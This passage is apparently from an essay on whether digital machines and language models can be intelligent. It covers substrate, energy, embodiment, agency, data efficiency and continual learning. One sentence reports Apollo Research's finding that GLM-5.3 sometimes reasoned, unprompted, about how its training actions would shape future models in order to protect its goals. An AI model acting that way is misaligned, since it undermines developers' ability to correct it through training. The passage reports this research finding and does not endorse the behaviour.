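Thagard's argument is persuasive if "depends on" means that the material affects speed and energy use. Similarly, a car's fuel consumption depends on its engine, but cars with very different engines can reach the same town. To show that chips can't be intelligent, we would also have to show that intelligence on chips would need more energy than anyone could supply. Thagard didn't claim this, and he didn't conclude that artificial intelligence was impossible.

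Chirimuuta makes this idea more precise. What a system does is *practically medium independent* if some formal description accounts for everything we know the system can do and can be run in a fundamentally different material with resources people could realistically have. Chirimuuta argues that the brain fails this test, because a description that included all its chemical signals would take too many resources to run on chips, while one that left them out would miss some of the brain's abilities.

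The argument relies on evolution favoring efficiency. Suppose we use someone's arm to send signals. If we count only "up" and "down", the arm carries one bit. If we can tell 32 angles apart, it carries five. The second code carries more because it exploits what is special about an arm, but that also makes it harder to transfer to a candle or a flag. Brains use a lot of energy, so Chirimuuta expects them to have evolved to exploit every useful property of living cells, which would make what they do impossible to transfer to silicon without using vastly more resources.

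This is a plausible account of why brains use so little energy, but a brain also has to be reliable. Chirimuuta notes that most signalling in the brain uses local chemistry, which takes little energy, while spikes, which take more, carry precisely timed messages over long distances. So brains have evolved to use more energy on a sturdier signal where a low-energy one isn't good enough. People also stay intelligent with a mild fever, after three cups of coffee, and as some of their neurons die, so their thinking can't depend very delicately on every chemical detail. Chirimuuta accepts that neuroscientists disagree about how much detail a model needs, and cites a very simplified model of part of the visual cortex that did surprisingly well against a more detailed one.

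Chirimuuta concludes only that "human-like AGI running on digital hardware is not feasible", and defines human-like AGI as a system that gets the full set of human capacities, including consciousness and understanding, by approximating the brain's own algorithms. Language models are not an attempt to do this. Chirimuuta allows that artificial networks may have, now or in the future, an "alien" kind of information processing that we might want to call intelligence. To rule out all digital intelligence, one would also have to assume that the brain's way of being intelligent is the only one.

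Simulating a brain could also be infeasible without being impossible. Chris Eliasmith and Terry Stewart estimated in 2020 that an artificial network the size of a human brain would need half a gigawatt on the computers of the time, about as much as a nuclear power plant produces. That would be an absurd amount of power for one mind, but existing plants could supply it. If intelligence required a simulation of every molecule in the brain, the energy needed might exceed anything available on Earth, and no foreseeable engineering would help. Chirimuuta leaves open which of these situations we are in, and suggests that someone should estimate the resources needed to simulate the chemistry of even one neural circuit.

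High energy use is not a limit in principle, and it doesn't count against a machine on any of the usual definitions of intelligence. Legg and Hutter's formula has no term for electricity. Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in learning, so a learner that needs only three examples is efficient in his sense even if it uses a great deal of electricity.

### Do continuous signals give brains extra powers?

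A digital computer stores every quantity with a limited number of digits, whereas the voltage in a neuron can vary smoothly. Seth points out that a computer can usually only approximate continuous processes. If thinking depended on the digits that a computer leaves out, a digital copy of a brain would not reproduce the brain's thinking accurately.

Noise puts a limit on how many of those digits can matter. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, showed that a single measurement of a continuous signal can carry at most

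C = ½ log₂(1 + S/N) bits,

where S is the power of the signal and N is the power of the noise, if the noise follows a normal distribution. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 1,000, this gives ½ log₂(1,001), or about 5 bits.

| Signal-to-noise ratio | Bits per sample | Levels we can reliably tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.7 | 3 |
| 100 | 3.3 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 5.0 | 32 |
| 1,000,000 | 10.0 | 1,000 |

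Each extra bit of precision requires about four times the ratio of signal power to noise power. Computers routinely use 16-bit numbers, which distinguish 65,536 levels. If a computer samples a noisy signal often enough and uses enough bits for each sample, the rounding errors are much smaller than the noise already in the signal. This is why we can listen to a digital recording of a violin without missing anything we could have heard.

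Small errors in a digital copy of a brain can grow, as they do in a weather simulation, until the copy diverges from the original. But noise has the same effect on the original, which wouldn't repeat its history exactly if restarted from almost the same state. A noisy synapse can slightly change the course of a person's thoughts without making that person less intelligent.

Unlimited precision would make some neural networks more powerful than a Turing machine. In the 1990s Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag studied idealised networks whose weights could be any real number, including those with infinitely many digits. One such weight could contain the answers to infinitely many yes-or-no questions, including ones that no program can answer in general. For example, its nth binary digit could be 1 if the nth computer program eventually stops and 0 if it runs forever. A network that could read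 these digits could answer those questions. If the weights are ordinary fractions, the networks lose this extra power.

To read the 100th digit, the network would have to distinguish values that differ by one part in 2^100, or about 10^30. If noise leaves only five bits of precision, the network can't read any digit after the fifth. Something would also have had to put the right digits there, and neither evolution nor learning could have found out what they were. So the fact that a brain's signals are continuous gives us no reason to think that brains can compute more than digital machines. Penrose suspects that brains use undiscovered physics that no computer could simulate, but the existence of such physics doesn't follow from the signals being continuous.

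In *The Resilience of Computationalism*, Piccinini responds to several other arguments that brains differ from computers. Brains use chemical signals, but so does DNA computing. Brains have to act in real time, but so do many computers. Neurons are active even without input, but what a computer does also depends on its internal state. In response to the argument that brains use continuous signals, Piccinini notes that neurons communicate mainly by spikes, which either happen or don't, so a brain is not an analogue computer in the strict sense either.

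He thinks we need a better account of computation before we can say whether brains compute, so he doesn't claim to have proved that they do. But even if they don't, it wouldn't follow that a computer can't be intelligent, just as a digital watch can tell the time by computing it even though a sundial tells the time without computing.

### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Philosophers have used a thought experiment to argue that silicon could support a mind. Surgeons replace your neurons one at a time, each with an electronic part that always gives the same outputs as the neuron for the same inputs, until none of the originals are left. Your brain's organisation stays the same at every stage, so you go on talking and acting as you would have without the operation. It seems unlikely that replacing any single neuron could have made you stop being conscious, so supporters of the argument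 conclude that you still are.

Block objects that this argument assumes its conclusion. If consciousness depends on living tissue, your experience might change during the operation even though your behaviour didn't. But his objection doesn't apply to intelligence. If intelligence is performance or efficiency in learning, it can't change while everything you do and learn stays the same.

People who think intelligence lies in the understanding behind a performance should also accept the result, unless they mean conscious understanding. Pelczar argues that thinking depends only on how the signals leaving a brain relate to those entering it. Most functionalists disagree, because they think Block's giant table of conversations could in principle have the right inputs and outputs without thinking. Replacing neurons one at a time doesn't raise this problem, because it also preserves the organisation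 inside the brain.

A stronger objection to the argument is that such parts couldn't exist. Seth gives several reasons for doubt, drawing on Cao and the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. Neurons use nitric oxide as a signal, and because this gas passes through cell membranes, an electronic neuron would have to detect it in an unmanageable number of places. Some spikes seem to protect the neuron that fires them from a build-up of harmful chemicals, so its signals are partly a by-product of staying alive. Silicon parts would behave at least a little differently, and the differences might add up.

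These difficulties are serious for a surgeon but less so for someone who wants to simulate a whole brain, because simulated neurons would respond to simulated nitric oxide and need no chemical sensors. The difficulty then becomes the amount of computation needed to simulate so much chemistry. The copy also only has to be close enough to stay intelligent, not perfect as a strict version of the thought experiment would require. Healthy human brains differ from each other far more than a good replacement part would differ from a neuron.

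The thought experiment therefore can't prove that chips could do everything neurons do. It does suggest that if they could, a brain made of chips would be as intelligent as the one it replaced. It doesn't directly support the claim that LLMs are intelligent, because nobody built them by copying a brain neuron by neuron.

### Is intelligence more like a storm or a sum?

A computer can only simulate rain, but it can really do arithmetic, and Searle's comparison with a simulated rainstorm doesn't show which of these thinking is more like. Seth explains the difference by asking what makes something a storm or an addition. A storm consists partly of water and wind, and a computer simulating one contains neither. Adding means getting from two numbers to their total in a suitable way, and a computer that simulates an accountant adding up a bill does that. A simulation of something is sure to be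 the real thing only if computation is sufficient for it.

We can test which group intelligence belongs to by looking at what the computer produces. A simulated storm produces numbers that describe rain, but a simulated navigator produces a course that a real ship can follow, and a simulated chess player produces moves that can beat a real opponent. In the last two cases the product of the thinking is information, so nothing is lost when a computer produces it. Physical skills such as carpentry also need a body, but a computer connected to a saw makes real decisions about where to cut the wood.

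So if intelligence means performance, a program that simulates it has it, just as a program that simulates arithmetic does arithmetic. The same is true if intelligence means efficiency in learning, because a program that simulates a quick learner and masters a new game after three rounds has learned the game quickly. It also seems true of functional understanding, because a simulation that goes through all the steps of an inference is drawing that inference.

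Conscious understanding may be different. If the feeling of grasping a proof depends on the chemistry of living cells, a simulated mathematician might lack it, just as a simulated storm lacks water. Seth thinks something like this is likely. He also thinks that accurate enough simulations may count as intelligent, even though he describes an LLM's processing as an impoverished caricature of how humans process language.

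### Moving and copying a model

Because a language model's weights are numbers, the same model can run on different kinds of hardware. Neuromorphic chips, which imitate some features of the brain, keep memory close to processing and often send signals only when something changes, which saves energy. In 2025 researchers adapted a language model with 370 million parameters to run on Intel's neuromorphic chip Loihi 2.

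Suppose engineers move a leading model to a neuromorphic chip and it gives exactly the same answers using a thousandth of the energy. Anyone who thought the model was unintelligent only because of its old hardware would have to say it had become intelligent, even though its abilities and reasoning had not changed. Critics such as Chirimuuta can avoid this odd result. Most neuromorphic chips are still made of conventional silicon and copy only the brain's electrical signals, which in Chirimuuta's view leaves out too much of what brains do. But on that view, a better chip would not be enough to make a model intelligent, because a different kind of system would also have to run on it.

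In 2022 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, introduced the term "mortal computation" for learning that gives up this freedom to move models around and is tied to one particular piece of hardware. He calls ordinary software immortal because it can outlive any machine it runs on. Moving software between machines requires every chip to follow its instructions exactly, which takes energy. A cheaper device could learn to use its own irregular components, as Thompson's circuits did, but what it had learned would be useless on any other device and would be lost when the device broke.

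Seth uses this idea to argue against conscious AI. He argues that brains are so efficient that, if they compute at all, their computations are probably mortal, so we can't expect to move them to silicon. To turn this into an argument about intelligence, we would have to show that being tied to particular hardware makes a system more intelligent, not just more efficient.

Hinton himself has argued almost the opposite in talks since 2023, saying that digital hardware may be the better basis for intelligence because identical copies of a model can share what they learn. During training, thousands of copies can each process a different batch of text and compute how to adjust their weights. The system averages these adjustments and every copy applies the result, so all of them learn from text that only one has processed.

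People can't do this, because no two brains are wired alike and the strength of one of my synapses would be useless in your brain. We have to put what we know into words, and speech conveys only about 40 bits a second. A single update to a trillion weights, at 16 bits each, contains 1.6 × 10^13 bits, which would take more than 12,000 years to read aloud at that rate. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because much of the update is redundant and a good sentence can change how someone thinks about a whole subject. But the difference helps explain how one model can contain more knowledge of law, medicine and chemistry than any person has time to learn.

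How much sharing adds to a machine's intelligence depends on the definition of intelligence. If intelligence is success across many environments, sharing helps a great deal, because the copies can practise in all of them at once. It helps much less under Chollet's definition, because everything the copies have read counts as the experience of a single learner. By that definition, a person who reached the same level of skill after reading a thousandth as much would be more intelligent than the machine.

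## Does intelligence require a body, a life or learning that never stops?

Copies of a language model can pool what they learn, but none of them has to find food, heal a wound or escape a predator. The biologist and philosopher Johannes Jaeger thinks this is one reason language models can't be generally intelligent. Other critics object that nearly all of a model's training is over before anyone uses it.

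### Organisms and algorithms

Jaeger (2024), in *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry*, counts seven abilities as parts of general intelligence. He thinks algorithms can handle reasoning, problem solving and some kinds of learning, but argues that they can't use common sense, set their own goals, deal with ambiguous situations or find new ways to represent what they know. He attributes these failures to three differences between algorithms and living things.

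Organisms make themselves. A cell's metabolism produces proteins and fats, and the conditions inside the cell let the proteins fold into working shapes. Some of those proteins sit in the membrane and control what enters and leaves, which maintains those conditions. Biologists call this autopoiesis, from the Greek for "self-making". A cell has to keep doing this or die, so it has a goal, staying alive, that nobody gave it. A program doesn't have to do anything to keep existing, and we can leave it on a disk for years and it will run as well as before. Jaeger concludes that a program's goals always come from the people who build or use it.

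Organisms also don't separate symbols from matter the way computers do. A gene is a kind of code for a protein, but the cell reads its genes with enzymes that it built by reading its genes. Software normally runs on hardware that it didn't build. Jaeger thinks this cuts a program off from the physical world, even inside a robot, because people have to supply its sensors and motors.

Finally, organisms face problems that nobody has defined for them. Jaeger borrows a distinction between small and large worlds from the statistician Leonard Savage. Chess is a small world, because the rules define which moves are legal. An organism lives in a large world, where information is scarce and often misleading, and it has to work out what matters before it can solve anything. Even a bacterium can tell food from poison, because it has evolved to pick out what affects its survival.

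Grass is self-making too, so self-making isn't enough for general intelligence, and Jaeger has to show that it is necessary. We can test this by checking whether models lack the four abilities. Someone who tells a chatbot that her talk is tomorrow and her slides are a mess hasn't defined a problem, but she will usually get sensible suggestions. An agent that receives a vague complaint about a large program has to work out which few of the program's thousands of files matter. This is a practical version of the frame problem, the problem of telling which facts are relevant in a situation. Jaeger said in 2026 that AI had made no progress on it since the 1950s, but agents couldn't complete a day's programming without handling it fairly well.

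Jaeger could reply that the files are relevant only to the person who wants the program fixed, and that the agent has nothing to lose. That is true, but working out what is relevant to a task is different from having something matter to you. A locksmith can know which pin is jamming a stranger's lock without caring whether the door opens, and the models' work is evidence that a system can work out what is relevant even if nothing matters to it.

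### The uses of an engine block

Jaeger made part of this case earlier with the computer scientist Andrea Roli and the biologist Stuart Kauffman. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, consider what we can do with the engine block of a car. It could also serve as the chassis of a tractor or a heavy paperweight, its cylinders could hold bottles of wine, and its corners could crack coconuts. Their argument goes roughly like this:

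1. A generally intelligent system must be able to discover new uses for things.
2. Nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance, and we can't deduce one use from another. Knowing that an engine block makes a good paperweight doesn't tell us that it can open a coconut.
3. An algorithm can only deduce things from the objects, properties and rules in its program and data.
4. So an algorithm can't discover new uses, and can't be generally intelligent.

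They argue that a robot's body wouldn't help. Suppose a robot has to open a coconut with only an engine block. By moving at random, it might bump into the block and register that the block is hard and sharp. But it has no way to tell that this will be useful and that pushing the block to the left won't. If the solution takes several steps, and no step looks like progress until the last, the robot can succeed only by luck.

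The second step may be true, but a system can produce new things without having a list of them. Nobody can list every English sentence, yet people say new ones every day. In one sense we can even list the uses, because there are finitely many texts of up to 1,000 tokens, and they include every use that anyone could describe in a page or so. Nearly all the other texts are useless, so the hard part is picking out ideas that would work. Roli and colleagues would have to show that no algorithm can do this well, which doesn't follow from the uses being open-ended.

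The third step fits an old-fashioned planning program, but an LLM can suggest something that might work and revise it when it fails. Roli and colleagues anticipate a similar objection and reply that what a deep-learning system can find is already implicit in its data and in the objectives its designers chose. But if everything a system could work out counts as implicit in what it started with, we could say the same about people's discoveries.

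Psychologists test this kind of inventiveness by asking people to think of unusual uses for everyday objects. In 2023 Mika Koivisto and Simone Grassini gave the test to 256 people and three chatbots, using a rope, a box, a pencil and a candle. The chatbots' ideas scored higher on average, though the best human ideas were as good or better. Some of the chatbots' ideas may have come from their training data, and none had to work in practice. *World Models and Predictive Coding for Cognitive and Developmental Robotics* (2023) describes how robots can also learn what objects allow them to do, by acting on them and recording the results. Improvising with unfamiliar objects is still hard for robots, but that doesn't show it is impossible for algorithms.

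Roli and colleagues also cite Andrew Wiles, who compared proving Fermat's last theorem to stumbling around dark rooms until he found each light switch, and they say that such insights are not algorithmic. Two years later, Jaeger listed intricate proofs among the tasks at which algorithms outperform people, a view that fits the proofs of 2026 much better. If those proofs required insight, an algorithm can have it, and if they didn't, mathematical discovery requires less insight than the 2022 argument assumed.

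### Goals from outside

Jaeger gave his latest account in a July interview, Brain Inspired's *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (2026). He accepts that if intelligence is problem solving, current AI shows plenty of it. But he prefers an older idea of rationality as good judgement, which includes deciding which problems are worth solving. He says machines can't judge, because nothing is good or bad for something that doesn't have to work to stay in existence. He allows that people might one day build a device that can, but expects it to need a radically different design. He also says models have been reaching a plateau, which is hard to reconcile with METR's finding that the length of the tasks they can complete was doubling every few months.

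Soto and Sonnenschein (2025) argue in *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?* that any agency a machine seems to have belongs to the people who made it. They ask whether the machine or its creator would decide if the machine's actions had succeeded. *A Matter of Time* (2026) points out that a system can get better at a task without success meaning anything to the system.

All of this could be true of a very intelligent machine. Chen and colleagues admit that LLMs don't form independent goals, but they deny that intelligence requires autonomy. They compare an LLM to the Oracle of Delphi, which they imagine answering accurately but only when asked. In the 1980s the neurologist Dominique Laplane and colleagues described people who were a little like this. These patients, who had damage deep in the brain, would sit for hours doing nothing and, by their own account, thinking about nothing.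 They could still do a task when asked, and their intelligence was largely intact.

An engineer could make an agent more independent by adding a short script that tells it every morning to look through a company's software, choose the most important problem and fix it. The agent would then start work without waiting for a person, but the script wouldn't make it more intelligent. *Modelling the Threat from AI* notes that bacteria and slime moulds had robust agency long before cognition evolved. Legg and Hutter's formula also doesn't require an agent to have its own goals, since the rewards come from the environment.

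So the ability to start unprompted and having something at stake are both forms of independence. But the agent still has to decide which problem is most important, and doing that well is part of intelligence. We know less about how good models are at this. People chose all the famous open problems that models solved in 2026, so those results are little evidence that models can judge what is worth doing.

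Will Conner, a reader of Daily Nous, thought Chen and colleagues had dismissed autonomy too quickly. He suggested that a generally intelligent system must be able to transfer knowledge between domains, form new goals in new situations and pursue them adaptively. If so, he argued, LLMs can't be generally intelligent even in principle, because they lack agency.

Whether current agents meet this condition depends on which goals count. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) treat agency as a set of abilities that come in degrees, including planning, making decisions and learning from feedback. A sponge larva that swims towards light has a little agency, and so does a robotic vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room. In the latest version (July 2026), they say that people mostly set an AI agent's final goals, while the agent forms its own sub-goals and plans. An agent asked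 to fix a program might find a faulty test, decide to repair it first, and change its plan when the repair fails. The agent would be pursuing a new goal adaptively, but for a purpose someone else chose.

Chen and colleagues observed in February 2026 that even coding agents typically act only when a user gives them a task. But in October the safety lab Apollo Research reported in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* that the model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned, unprompted, about how its actions in training would shape future models, apparently to protect goals it believed its developers wanted.

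If Conner means that a system must choose its own final goals, present agents mostly fail, but this seems to result from how developers build them. Nothing about a language model prevents someone from giving it a broad standing aim and letting it choose its own projects. Jaeger would say that those projects still came from outside. But natural selection gave us our basic drives, and we still call them our own. He answers that an organism's drives now arise from the work of keeping itself alive. This explains why a hungry person wants food but doesn't explain well why a mathematician wants to prove a theorem.

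### Aliens, bodies and feedback

Chen and colleagues also deny that general intelligence requires a body. They say we would call a brain in a vat intelligent, or a disembodied alien that talked to us by radio. They add that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not make him less intelligent, even though he communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech.

Daniel Story objected on Daily Nous that this doesn't fit Chen and colleagues' own definition, which says a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks that people can. Controlling a body is one of those tasks, and the alien can't do it. The word "almost" allows some exceptions, but Story is right that Chen and colleagues can't define general intelligence by what humans do and then dismiss a human ability as anthropocentric. Conner added that the alien may show only that something can be intelligent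 without a body, not that it can be generally intelligent. He also pointed out that Hawking had a body, and that people who think embodiment matters are usually thinking of feedback from the environment.

Hawking is also a weak example because he fell ill at about 21, after he had learned about the world as an active child. Children with spinal muscular atrophy, a disease that weakens the muscles, are a better example. Many never walk, yet as a group they do about as well on intelligence tests as other children. But they still get a great deal of feedback, because they can see and hear, and other people respond to what they do.

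An LLM that only answers questions gets very little feedback, but an agent gets some whenever it runs a program and reads the result. Developers can also connect a model to a robot, as Google DeepMind did in 2025 when it adapted its Gemini model to control robot arms that could fold origami and pack a lunch box. Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, agree with Searle that adding sensors and limbs to a program doesn't give it understanding, because the program still processes only numbers. Their main concern is consciousness, and their argument doesn't rule out a robot that learns from its mistakes. Clumsiness and a lack of physical experience are therefore weaknesses of present systems that better robots could reduce.

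### How much a child needs to hear

Elisa Freschi argued on Daily Nous that Chen and colleagues' comparison with a slow-learning chess master understates the difference between a child and an LLM. Researchers who study children's language estimate that a child hears between 2 and 7 million words a year, or fewer than 100 million by age 12. Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, which is more than 100,000 times as many as a child hears by that age.

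Yann LeCun estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and that the optic nerves carry about 2 million bytes a second. At that rate, the child has taken in about 10^14 bytes through the eyes, roughly the same as 30 trillion tokens of text at three bytes each.

| Learner | What it takes in | Approximate amount |
|---|---|---|
| Child by the age of 12 | Speech | Less than 100 million words |
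| Llama 3 | Text | 11 trillion words |
| Child by the age of four | Signals from the eyes | 10^14 bytes |
| Model trained on 30 trillion tokens | Text | 10^14 bytes |

LeCun's figures narrow the gap in learning efficiency between children and language models, but they don't close it. Much of what we see is repetitive, and blind children still learn to speak and reason. Evolution also gives children a head start, but the genome is too small to hold much more than a good way of learning.

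An LLM also learns far more facts than a child does. The BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, makes a fairer comparison by limiting models to 100 million words or fewer. On some tests of language, the best design in the first year did better than models trained on trillions of words. None of these small models could write software or hold a good conversation, so the result is mostly about grammar. Still, a better design greatly reduced the text needed for the same score. Today's inefficiency counts heavily against the training procedure on Chollet's definition, but nobody has proved that a language model must need as much text as current ones do.

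### LeCun's world models

LeCun uses his estimate to argue that text is too poor a source for learning how the physical world works. He thinks an intelligent system needs a world model so that it can choose actions by predicting their results. He also argues that an LLM is likely to drift from a correct answer as it writes, because every token adds another chance of error. That would follow if errors were independent and the model never corrected them, but models now often correct their mistakes.

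His alternative is a network that predicts an abstract description of what will happen instead of every detail. Let E(x) be the network's description of a scene x, and let a be an action. Training makes a predictor, P, as accurate as possible by reducing the distance between

P(E(x), a) and E(x′),

where x′ is the scene that actually follows. If someone knocks a glass off a table, the network can predict that the glass will fall without predicting where every splinter will land. To reach a goal, the system tries out actions in the model and picks those whose predicted result is closest to the goal.

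LeCun's team at Meta tested this in 2025 with V-JEPA 2. They trained the model on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. When they gave it pictures of the goal, it could plan how to pick up and move unfamiliar objects in laboratories it had never seen. It succeeded in roughly two-thirds to four-fifths of these attempts.

Chen and colleagues reply that a system has a world model if it can predict what would happen under different circumstances. By this standard LLMs have world models, though Chai and Railton think the models' reasoning about hypothetical situations is still shallow. Chen and colleagues add that language compresses what people have learned about the world, and that LLMs can use this knowledge for tasks that aren't purely linguistic, such as suggesting experiments in biology.

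LeCun's criticism is strongest for tasks that involve space and movement, and the models' trouble with counting objects and following shuffled cups fits it well. But many leading models already train on images and video, so the criticism doesn't fully apply to them. His own system is also a neural network that runs on ordinary chips, and it uses transformers. If he is right, text alone is not enough and developers need a different training method, but a digital machine could still be intelligent.

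### Learning from people or from the world

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, thinks LLMs learn the wrong thing. In September 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that they learn to predict what a person would say, not what will happen. A squirrel tries something, sees the result and adjusts, but an LLM in ordinary use gets no such correction. Sutton also doesn't count predicting the next token as a real goal, because the prediction doesn't change the world. He thinks understanding a squirrel would get us most of the way to understanding human intelligence.

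An essay in Big Think argues that general intelligence can't arise in a system that only receives data, because to find out whether one thing causes another, we have to change the first and see what happens to the second. A falling barometer, for example, is usually followed by bad weather, but pushing the needle down doesn't bring a storm. This argument is a good reason to let models act, but it is less of a problem for what they learn from text, because the text includes reports of experiments that other people have done.

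Sutton's objection applies best to a base model. When developers use reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, the model does have a goal and gets feedback when it is wrong. *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, a 2025 essay by Sutton and David Silver, gives the example of AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system. AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs by people and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker. It includes a pretrained language model, so imitating people can be a useful first step towards learning from experience. But imitation may also hold a system back. Chai and Railton cite AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself and improved as its developers removed human input.

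Sutton is right that a model in service usually doesn't learn from its work as an employee would. Its weights stay the same until the developers train it again.

### Learning after training

A model with fixed weights can still learn within a single prompt. Suppose a prompt contains examples (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ), and the model has to predict the y that belongs with a new x. A simple learner might predict w · x, starting with w = 0. One training step of size η on the examples changes w to η Σ yᵢxᵢ, so its prediction becomes

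η Σ yᵢ(xᵢ · x).

This is a sum of the earlier answers, each weighted by how closely its example resembles the new one. A simplified attention layer can compute the same sum without changing any of its weights. In 2023 Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showed that small transformers trained on such problems learned to do something very similar. Commercial models are far more complicated, but this case shows how a network with fixed weights can contain a learning procedure.

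Google tested a larger case in 2024 with Kalamang, a language of New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers. Its model Gemini 1.5 Pro received a grammar of about 500 pages, a word list and about 400 translated sentences in its prompt, and then translated English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. Seth Aycock and colleagues later found, using other models, that most of the benefit of such a book came from its translated examples and little from its explanations of grammar, so the models were not learning quite as a linguist would.

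This kind of learning disappears when the conversation ends. Developers work around this by letting agents write notes to files, which the agents can search and reread weeks later. Notes work well for facts and decisions, such as why a team rejected a design. They work less well for skills, just as reading instructions for playing the violin is a poor substitute for practising it.

A network can keep learning if its weights continue to be adjusted, but this can destroy what it has already learned. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network to add 1 to other numbers and then to add 2. As it learned the second task, it quickly lost the ability to do the first. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and it happens because the same weights store many different things. Continued training can also reduce a network's ability to learn. Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues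 (2024) gave a network thousands of image-recognition tasks in a row, and its accuracy on each new task fell from 89% early on to 77% by the 2,000th.

Dohare's team largely prevented the decline by continually resetting a few of the network's least useful units. Jessy Lin and colleagues (2025) reduced forgetting in a language model by changing only the small part of its memory most relevant to each new fact. After ordinary retraining on new facts, the model's score on an older set of questions dropped by 89%, but with the new method it dropped by only 11%. SEAL, another system from 2025, writes notes about a new text and trains itself on them. Its accuracy on questions about the text, which it had to answer without seeing the text again, rose from 33.5% to 47%, but it still tended to forget earlier material after many updates.

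These methods show that developers choose to keep a model's weights fixed, although nobody has made lifelong learning work as well for a language model as it does for a person. Developers also have practical reasons not to let a model keep changing. A model that has changed since its safety tests may no longer be safe, and users can train it to behave badly. In 2016, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day of launch after users got it to post abuse.

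### A man who could not form new memories

David Duffy, another reader of Daily Nous, compared LLMs to people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a disorder that damages memory and often leads people to make up what they can't recall. He thought that people with such problems could still be generally intelligent. Henry Molaison is the best-studied case of severe memory loss. In 1953, when he was 27, a surgeon treated his epilepsy by removing parts of both sides of his brain, including much of the hippocampus. From then until his death in 2008, he could form almost no new memories of facts or events. He could follow a conversation, but forgot it soon after something distracted him. Two years after the operation, he scored 112 on an intelligence test, slightly higher than his score before it.

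Molaison's case is good evidence that a person can remain intelligent without forming lasting memories of new facts. But he had learned from experience for 27 years, and he could still acquire some skills. The psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace a star while looking at his hand in a mirror. He improved over three days, although each day he believed he had never tried it. An LLM with fixed weights can't improve like this between conversations unless it has notes to read.

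The comparison is therefore a good reply to the claim that a system must keep learning to be intelligent at all. It is a weaker reply to Sutton, who cares about what a system can become. Molaison could solve puzzles and talk sensibly, but he could not have trained for a new profession, and he needed others to look after him for the rest of his life.
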